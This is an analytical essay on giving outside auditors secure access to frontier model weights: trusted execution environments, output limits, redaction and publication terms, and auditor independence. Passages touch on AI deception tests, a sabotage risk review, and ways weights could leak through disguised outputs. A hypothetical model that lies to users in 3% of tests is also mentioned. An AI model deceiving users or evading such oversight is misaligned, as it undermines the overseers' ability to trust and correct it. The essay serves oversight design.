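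A remote interface avoids travel but needs stricter controls, since nobody can see who is using it. RAND describes two versions that could meet SL3. One offers only functions that the company's security team has approved as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, for instance, the user could send a list of numbers representing the input and receive the results of the final layer. The other lets users run any code but strictly limits the output.

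Auditors should usually prefer an environment that doesn't limit them to a fixed menu of functions. No menu can cover every experiment, and RAND's example doesn't return activations from the middle of the model, which many probes need. Security teams also have good reason to keep the menu short, because some functions can leak the weights. A function that returns one weight at a time can expose the whole model if someone calls it enough times. A function that lets users define their own score and returns the result can also leak the weights, though less obviously.

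Switching to either version would take work, even for auditors the company trusts completely. According to RAND, many popular programs for interpretability research give the user full access to the weights and so don't meet SL3. The company or the auditor would have to adapt them, ideally before the audit begins.

### How trusted execution environments work

So far the company has controlled the machine, which protects the weights but leaves the auditor exposed. The company could read the auditor's tests or secretly run them on a different model. A trusted execution environment addresses both problems by keeping data and code hidden from the machine's operator and by proving which code is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

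1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the environment holds in memory. An operator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.
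3. As each piece of software loads, the system computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints. This report is the hardware attestation.
4. The company and the auditor each check the report against the software they have agreed to use. If everything matches, the company sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the tests, both encrypted.
5. The software runs the tests, releases the agreed results and shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key.

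The fingerprints are most useful if outsiders can build the software from its public source code and get the same fingerprints. Otherwise, they learn only that the machine is running some fixed program, not what it does.

The company may also want to hide parts of the code that runs its model, and the auditor may want to hide its methods. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if software can verify that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. An auditor could still disguise weights as test scores, so the environment still needs an output limit.

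Hardware attestation alone doesn't show that the company has loaded the right weights, so the software should also compute a fingerprint of the weights, which the auditor should compare with one taken from the servers that customers use. If those servers can't produce a trustworthy fingerprint, the auditor can send the same prompts to both versions and compare the output probabilities. This test would probably expose a crude substitution but might miss a careful one.

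### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. The team used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology problems, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

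The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the rest was spent writing, reviewing and approving the code. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it on protected hardware, but not that either would trust the system with a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the central milestone for this reason.

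*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests, announced in August 2026, in which outside testers could not see a Gemini model's weights and Google could not see the testers' prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and judged the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

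Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint, and they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the hardware attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

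The method assumes that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. In this pilot, Google Cloud operated the machine, and AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from Google. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the full design would require. The setup still gave good protection against prompts leaking accidentally into training data, which is a serious problem even when everyone is honest.

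Both pilots used only prompts and replies, which is their main limitation as tests of weight-level access. Nobody recorded activations, computed gradients or fine-tuned a test copy. The hardware could in principle run code for these tasks, but the company would have to review it for ways to leak the weights, which is harder than reviewing code that collects replies.

Model size is another obstacle. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example would need at least 13 H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, just to hold its weights. The timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model, and the 2024 team said this risk needed research. OpenMined says protected hardware slows a single processor by less than 5%, but Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools in general must become more efficient at large scale before companies can rely on them. They also note that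 the 2024 setup needed all parties online at once.

### When the hardware fails

Researchers have broken some trusted execution environments. Manufacturers have fixed many of the flaws, but others may still be undiscovered. An audit arrangement should therefore remain reasonably safe even if the protected hardware fails.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was a sensible next step for protecting weights, though not ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 includes it but calls for four independent layers of security in total. In an audit, the other layers could be a guarded building, an output limit enforced by a separate device, and a short list of named users. Both sides can also refuse to proceed if the chip reports outdated internal software, which prevents attacks through flaws the manufacturer has already fixed.

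If the machine is in the company's own data centre, a break in the chip's protection would threaten the auditors more than the company, because the company already has physical access and an outsider would still have to get into the building. Auditors who use a trusted execution environment to hide their tests should therefore check who can physically reach the machine. If the company can, they should save their most valuable tests for another occasion or add contractual protection.

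### A neutral or government host

Moving the machine to a third party's data centre would make it harder for the company to interfere. Trask and colleagues' 2024 design allows this because neither side has to trust whoever runs the machine. In the 2026 version, whoever launches the environment gains one special power, the ability to switch it off. An AI company could use that power to end an audit that was going badly, which is another reason for the auditor to prefer a neutral host.

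Like a government host, however, a neutral host gives thieves a second place to try to steal the company's weights. At RAND's SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve every copy of the weights. A neutral host makes the most sense when the tests are very sensitive and the model is not at the frontier. For the newest models, the company's own site is probably safer.

A government laboratory could also host the machine, but its security varies, as any other host's does. UK AISI (2026) published an update in October on recent security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work. A government can also support secure evaluations without holding any weights. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

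### Checking what leaves

An output limit controls only how much data leaves, so output checkers review what the data contains. In a statistics centre, they ask whether a table could identify someone. In an audit of weights, they would ask whether a file could contain weights, reveal how the company trains its models, or help someone misuse the model.

One person can check only a small fraction of the text that an output limit of 100 MB a day allows through. At about six bytes a word, 100 MB of plain English is roughly 17 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 0.7 MB, so reading one day's allowance would take nearly 140 checkers. A team with one checker should plan to take out notes and selected transcripts rather than everything the model wrote.

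Numbers are harder to check by eye. Someone could hide weights in the last digits of a million probe scores, and the scores would look normal. Software can limit how much data fits by rounding the scores, which loses almost nothing the auditor needs. A full score takes up 32 bits, but one rounded to three decimal places carries only about 10, so a million rounded scores could hide at most about 1.2 MB. The company could approve standard formats for scores and graphs in advance, release files in those formats automatically, and have people check only the rest.

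*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that natural language is extremely compressible, whereas weights generally are not. If the limit on outgoing data applies to compressed files, auditors can take out more notes without letting a thief take out much more of the weights.

Output checking slows the auditor and costs the company money. If a checker takes two days to clear each set of outputs, a team with a week to test a model gets only two or three chances to consult colleagues outside. The agreement should set a deadline for each check and require the company to provide a substitute when the checker is away. It should also separate these checks from the review of the final report for secrets, so that a checker looking for leaked weights has no reason to withhold a graph that makes the company look bad.

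### Hiding the tests from the company

Monitoring that detects weight theft can also show the company what the auditor is testing. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) includes manual checks on samples of the data going in and out, and automatic blocking of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Auditors routinely make such attempts, so without an exemption the system might suspend their accounts. It would also leave the company with a record of every prompt.

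That record matters most if the auditor wants to reuse the tests. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. A leak can be accidental, for example if an engineer adds a folder of old logs to the training data. A company that knew exactly which probe an auditor used could also train a later model to avoid triggering it.

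The company should monitor auditors too, because a thief could otherwise avoid monitoring by stealing an auditor's account. It can track the things that reveal theft, such as how much data leaves, which files a program opens and when people log in. It can encrypt the auditors' prompts and code before storing them, and let an independent person hold the key. If an alarm goes off, that person can unlock the relevant records for the security team and tell the auditor what the team saw.

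Nobody who trains models should have access to the logs either, and the company should delete them on a fixed date. Auditors can reduce the damage from a leak by developing their methods on ordinary prompts and running the secret prompts only once, near the end. A team that plans to publish its tests needs few of these precautions, but a government institute with a secret set of questions about biological weapons needs nearly all of them.

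## Protecting trade secrets while letting auditors publish

A secure environment can keep the weights from leaving, but the public learns nothing from the audit unless the auditor's findings are released. The company usually wants to read the report first. It has a good reason under trade secret law, but some of the 2026 agreements let companies remove far more than trade secrets.

### What counts as a trade secret

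The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, use nearly the same test. Information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

The weights of a closed model easily qualify as trade secrets. Training methods can qualify too, including recipes for mixing and filtering data. Even records of failed experiments may qualify, because they would save a competitor from repeating the same experiments.

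Showing a trade secret to an auditor doesn't end its protection, provided the auditor has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their rights in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no such duty. A confidentiality agreement creates the duty and also counts as a reasonable step to protect the secret. A company therefore can't refuse an audit on the ground that letting auditors bound by such an agreement study its model would forfeit its trade secrets. Publication is different because a court can award damages for it but can't undo what competitors have learned.

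Both laws generally allow people to work out a secret by studying something they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to. An audit contract should therefore forbid auditors from using their results to reconstruct the weights or the training methods.

It is less clear whether an auditor's findings can be trade secrets. Suppose an auditor discovers that a model lied to users in 3% of tests. The company could lose customers if the figure were published, but the figure wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Under US law, information can be a trade secret only if somebody else could gain economic value from disclosing or using it. A training recipe fits that requirement much better than an embarrassing test result does. However, a confidentiality agreement can cover information that isn't a trade secret, so the agreement's definition of "confidential" may matter more to an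 auditor than trade secret law.

Copyright is less important here. It generally protects works with a human author, and model weights probably do not qualify because an automated process sets them. US copyright law also bans breaking digital locks, and in 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt researchers who test AI models for bias and similar flaws. The ban mainly affects outsiders who work without permission. An auditor's contract should expressly authorise any copying and any attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

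Export rules can matter when the audit team is international. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. Such controls could return, so the company should check how export rules apply to each auditor before the work starts.

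### Exceptions for whistleblowers and the public interest

An auditor might discover that a company has concealed a serious incident, and the company might then refuse to let the auditor disclose it. Under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, courts must reject a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. Because this is a defence in court, the auditor may have to publish before knowing whether a judge will accept it. The defence also may not cover some findings, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having done anything wrong.

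The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 offers firmer protection to people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through work and report them. It covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the act itself. Whistleblowers can go straight to a public authority. They normally must first do so, and give it about three months to act, before going public, unless they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

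American law is narrower. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover publishing a report or talking to a journalist. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report those risks to their superiors or the authorities, but it doesn't protect external auditors.

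An auditor in the US who is alarmed by a model but finds no law that the company has broken could therefore have no statutory protection for telling anyone. The contract can partly fill this gap by including a reporting duty, like the one in CSDR's agreement for clinical trial data, and by naming the authorities that auditors can approach without the company's consent.

### Publication terms in 2026

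The table compares five arrangements. The terms for Apollo come from its own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Audit | What the company can keep out | What the auditor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Any conclusion that depends on non-public information; OpenAI also had to approve the post | METR described these powers in the post |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Non-public information | The report identified its exclusions |
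| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refused company attestations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Sensitive evidence, but Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis | That Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

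The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how much control over publication an auditor can give up in a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of others at software and research tasks, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept to the understanding if the findings had been alarming.

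"Non-public information" is a dangerously broad ground for redaction. Nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public until the auditor publishes it, including the finding that a safety system failed. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but its agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of non-public information. Apollo's terms are a little better because they rule out redacting a finding just for being unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because a company that dislikes a finding can usually call some of the evidence confidential.

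A company can also influence a report without removing anything. The METR and Redwood investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*. They said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Some of the changes may have improved the report, but readers can't judge this because a list of redactions doesn't record changes of emphasis. Auditors could keep a record of the company's comments and their own responses, and give it to whoever receives the full report.

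The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could distort Transluce's public findings. If OpenAI's tests for deception work on released models but fail on a more capable internal one, the public report can include only the successes. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding what its unreleased models can do, but it could protect that interest by letting Transluce describe a failure without naming the model or giving its scores. The ban could also end when the model is released.

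The full findings will at least go to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, so management can't hide them from everyone with authority over the company. This poses little risk to trade secrets, but the public still can't tell whether the committee acted on the findings.

Apollo has already used its right to discuss the limits on its work. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Readers can therefore take these limits into account if Apollo publishes a reassuring report. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum,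 which should make them easier to compare with those of other auditors that use it.

### What employees tell auditors

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It has to verify this independently, perhaps from logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally in a company attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

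The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a formal confirmation is better evidence than an informal remark. A company that confirms something false will also find it harder to blame a misunderstanding later. But the rule lets OpenAI choose which true statements to confirm. Apollo may also struggle to explain a refusal usefully, because "OpenAI would not confirm how long the monitor was off" reveals much of what the engineer said. A contract could require the company to confirm, correct or deny the statement within a few days, and let the auditor publish the answer. If the company failed to reply, the auditor would need permission to publish the statement itself.

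Employees take a larger risk than auditors in these conversations. On 1 October 2026, shortly before the talks over publication became public, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One was Tomek Korbak, the former contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

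These accounts don't establish what the researchers shared or whether an auditor needed it. A company is entitled to discipline staff who leak trade secrets, even if they work on safety. But the dismissals will probably make other employees more cautious, even in conversations that OpenAI has approved. US law gives them little protection, since the immunity for disclosures to officials and lawyers doesn't extend to a private auditor. The audit agreement should state which subjects employees can discuss, and the company should promise its staff in writing not to punish them for answering an auditor's questions on those subjects.

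### The negotiations over control

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. These sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to competitors.

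The talks also included a proposal for company employees to watch the embedded teams. Constant observation would make it harder for employees to speak candidly and would show the company what the auditors were looking for. Another proposal was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks of know-how with modest drawbacks if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and few other groups have comparable experience.

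According to the sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reserves the right to check and approve what new evaluators publish until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and leaves evaluators free to disclose any substantial cuts.

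Anthropic concedes a good deal in its reply. New evaluators may well misunderstand its models, but Anthropic could correct their errors by commenting on a draft, without a right to approve it. New evaluators are also the least able to resist pressure, because they have no record of published criticism and may badly want a second contract. Letting Anthropic approve their drafts is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

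OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its earlier requirement that its communications and legal teams approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reply does match the terms that Apollo and Transluce announced in November, which let OpenAI request redactions but don't require its approval for the whole report. Either OpenAI softened its position during the talks or that position was never as strict as the sources believed.

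### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Companies also redact their own safety reports, and an auditor who has read the full version can tell the public whether the cuts were fair. METR did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed these cuts on four criteria that METR had also used for an earlier pilot report.

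| Criterion | Question | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons correct? | Largely; one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and the fifth also concerned operational security |
| Balance | Do the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost |
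| Materiality | Do the cuts affect METR's disagreements with the report? | The removed information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The fourth criterion is the most useful to readers. A company could have an excellent reason to remove a passage that is also the main evidence for the audit's conclusion. Readers then need to know that the public version no longer supports that conclusion, even if the removal was justified.

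Elsewhere in the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found significant problems with the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) went further and concluded that the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's mild verdict on the redactions is therefore unlikely to be mere politeness, though no second auditor has checked it.

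The five passages were only part of what Anthropic kept private. It also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not assess whether the answers should have been public. Some of them affected the review. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic hadn't properly explained why the new model refused fewer tasks related to safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation. In other cases METR did publish what it learned, such as that an automated check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. A review of redactions should cover any private answer that changes the auditor's mind.

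METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research would have done worse on the same criteria. The redactions to its strongest evidence were plainly material, though they may still have been justified, since information about the pace of a company's research is valuable to its competitors. But this time the redactions were in METR's own report, so METR was a party to any dispute about them. A neutral person would have been better placed to judge them.

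### Drafting the publication terms

The best protection for an auditor is a closed list of grounds for redaction. A company might be allowed to remove only personal data and details that would help someone copy the model or its training methods, misuse the model, or attack the company. The contract should say that the auditor's conclusions are never confidential in themselves. A determined company can still stretch the list, because almost any fact about a model might help a competitor a little. To prevent this, the company should have to explain what harm publishing each passage it wants to remove would foreseeably cause, as the EU courts required of PTC Therapeutics. Occasionally a conclusion will be hazardous, for instance if it names the phrase that switches off a safeguard. The auditor can then report that the safeguard fails without saying how.

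A deadline for the company's review stops it from delaying a report until interest has faded. Ten working days might be enough for a report of ordinary length, after which the auditor could publish. But the company might miss the deadline by accident and the auditor might then publish something that helps an attacker, so the automatic right to publish should exclude technical details that the auditor has already marked as hazardous. A company can also meet the deadline by marking half the report as secret, so a deadline does little unless someone can rule on disputes about what is secret.

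That person should be an arbiter with no stake in either side, who can read the full report and decide within about a week. The arbiter could use METR's four criteria as the test. As with a review panel, the best-qualified people often have ties to AI companies. But an arbiter who knows too little will tend to side with the company, because a wrongful disclosure is obvious and permanent, while a wrongful redaction may never be noticed. The contract should name the arbiter and a substitute before the audit begins. As in the EU's procedure for platform data, the company should also have to propose an alternative to each cut, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

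Readers should be able to see where the company has cut something. The auditor can mark each redaction, give the reason for it and its approximate length, and say whether the missing evidence matters to the conclusion. This fails if the company can redact the explanation too, or if explaining the gap gives away the secret. The two sides could agree in advance on standard statements that the company would have no right to remove, such as "the removed evidence is essential to this conclusion". Even then, readers have to take the auditor's word for what the evidence showed.

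Auditors should delay publishing some findings. If an auditor discovers a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a weapon, publishing it at once could do more harm than good. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors provide for responsible disclosure periods, and the EU's Code of Practice normally limits such delays to 30 business days. A fixed limit may be too short for a flaw that requires retraining the model, but an open-ended delay would let the company avoid fixing it. The delay should cover only the details that an attacker could use. The auditor should be free to tell a regulator immediately, and to tell the public that a serious flaw exists unless even that would help attackers find it.

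Finally, auditors need protection from lawsuits. The company can promise not to sue them for trade secret theft, copyright infringement or computer misuse over work done in good faith and within the agreed rules. It should also promise not to retaliate, such as by ending their access early. These promises bind only the company, so a customer whose private conversation appears in a report could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer misuse law, but it can change the policy, which does not bind private plaintiffs.

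The company may also deny that the auditor acted in good faith. A small non-profit might withdraw a sound report rather than pay lawyers to argue the point for two years. The contract could require the company to prove bad faith and to pay the auditor's legal costs as they arise. The auditor would repay them only if a court found a deliberate breach. A statute could give auditors the same protection against everyone, including companies that would not agree to such a clause.

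## Choosing and paying auditors so that they stay independent

An auditor who is free to publish may still soften a finding to keep a client, protect an investment or get a job. AI companies currently choose their own auditors, and in 2026 some of those auditors had business ties to the company they were auditing or to its rivals. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that changing who picks and pays auditors can make them report far more honestly. Doing the same for weight-level audits is harder because so few people can carry them out.

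### Sources of pressure

| Pressure on the auditor | What the auditor may hope for or fear | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited company | Losing the contract | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Equity | A fall in the value of its own shares | Former AI company employees who still hold stock |
| Future work or employment | A job offer, or a sale of the whole firm | Goodfire, which OpenAI considered buying |
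| Selling tools or services | Damage to a larger business relationship | Accenture, which helps its clients adopt Claude |
| Ties to a rival | Pleasing an investor | Goodfire, with Anthropic as an investor |
| Continued access | Losing access to the next model | Transluce, whose second assessment at OpenAI has no final terms |

Equity is harder to ban than it looks, because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and former employees of a private company often can't sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while other team members should disclose theirs. This is a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor controls the conclusions in practice.

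### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

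Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 it became what Anthropic calls a premier partner for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and planned to make the tool available to tens of thousands of its developers. The two companies also launched a joint product for corporate technology chiefs and agreed to invest together in a Claude centre inside Accenture. A damaging evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Eight days before the Anthropic deal, Accenture had also named OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, as one of its primary AI partners, according to TechInformed. Both relationships give Accenture a reason to go easy on AI companies in general.

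On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 people published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition that Accenture does not meet.

Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. It also says that it remains responsible for safety, and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money but will pay directly because neither source exists yet.

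This is candid, but Anthropic didn't have to wait for a government. It could have given its money to independent trustees and let them choose the evaluator. It also didn't have to pick Accenture, which sells Anthropic's products. Anthropic has other evaluators, including METR, so the public doesn't depend on Accenture alone.

### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Buying Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic, would have cost OpenAI more than $5 billion, according to The Information. Another article from the same publication, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, describes OpenAI's talks with Goodfire as being about a possible acquisition or partnership. It reports that Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

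A possible sale can create a much stronger incentive than a fee. If a harsh finding cut a $5 billion price by 1%, Goodfire's owners would lose $50 million, many times the cost of a typical audit. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire could instead encourage harsh findings. Goodfire also makes tools for debugging models, so it benefits from finding bugs, especially those its tools can fix.

These ties matter little while Goodfire's work at OpenAI mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, because a company can reasonably hire a talented supplier with complicated ownership. The ties would become a serious problem if OpenAI used Goodfire's findings to reassure the public. In that case, an auditor without such ties should design the tests and sign the conclusions, and Goodfire could supply the software and explain how it works.

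### Evaluators that refuse payment

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. The two organisations haven't settled the details of the fuller assessment they plan for early 2027, so Transluce may have to write its first report while negotiating with OpenAI over the second assessment. Agreeing the terms of the second assessment before the first begins would reduce the pressure on Transluce.

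Free computing power can also be a valuable gift, and Transluce does accept it from OpenAI. The donated credits stolen from METR, for example, were worth about $600,000. An auditor that relies on credits from a company it audits should report their value as it would report a fee.

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies needs other funding, often from philanthropists. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. For instance, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. But if the same donors fund most of the evaluators, getting a second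 evaluator to check the first may provide less independence than it appears to.

Auditors can also come to identify with the staff they work beside. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks and make friends (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, so keeping them away from staff would do more harm than good. It would be better to rotate the auditors on site and have colleagues who never worked there review the draft report.

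### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a certified private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories at random into two groups. The control group kept the old system. For the other group, they changed several things at once:

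- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

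Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Firms that audited factories in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so the difference didn't come simply from better auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary) compared with the control group, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

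The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package. A company that adopted only central payment couldn't count on the same result. The auditors in Gujarat also measured soot in chimneys, which anyone with the right equipment can check against a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be, and two honest interpretability teams may disagree about what a probe has found.

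The AI market also differs from Gujarat's, which had hundreds of factories and enough interchangeable auditors to assign them at random. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each may need an auditor with a particular skill. Gujarat's factories had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could punish them or shut them down. An honest report on an AI model may give the developer no such reason unless it goes to a body with similar powers.

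AI audits are in one respect easier to check than factory pollution audits. A company can save the exact model and settings, so a second auditor can repeat the first one's test months later. By the time a second inspector reaches a factory, the smoke has dispersed and the factory may be burning different fuel.

### What financial audit law does

Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law limits what else can pass between them. Much of the American law dates from the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron's accounting fraud came to light, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which applies to listed companies:

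- An auditor can't also keep a client's books, design its financial systems or provide several other services.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer, the firm must normally wait a year before auditing that client again.
- Independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor and set its fee.
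- A public overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them.

EU law goes further on rotation and normally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions.

American rules also forbid close business relationships between auditors and clients. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed clients for six months because it had audited the software maker PeopleSoft while earning money from installing PeopleSoft's products and developing software with the company. Accenture's position at Anthropic is similar, and a comparable rule for AI would probably bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

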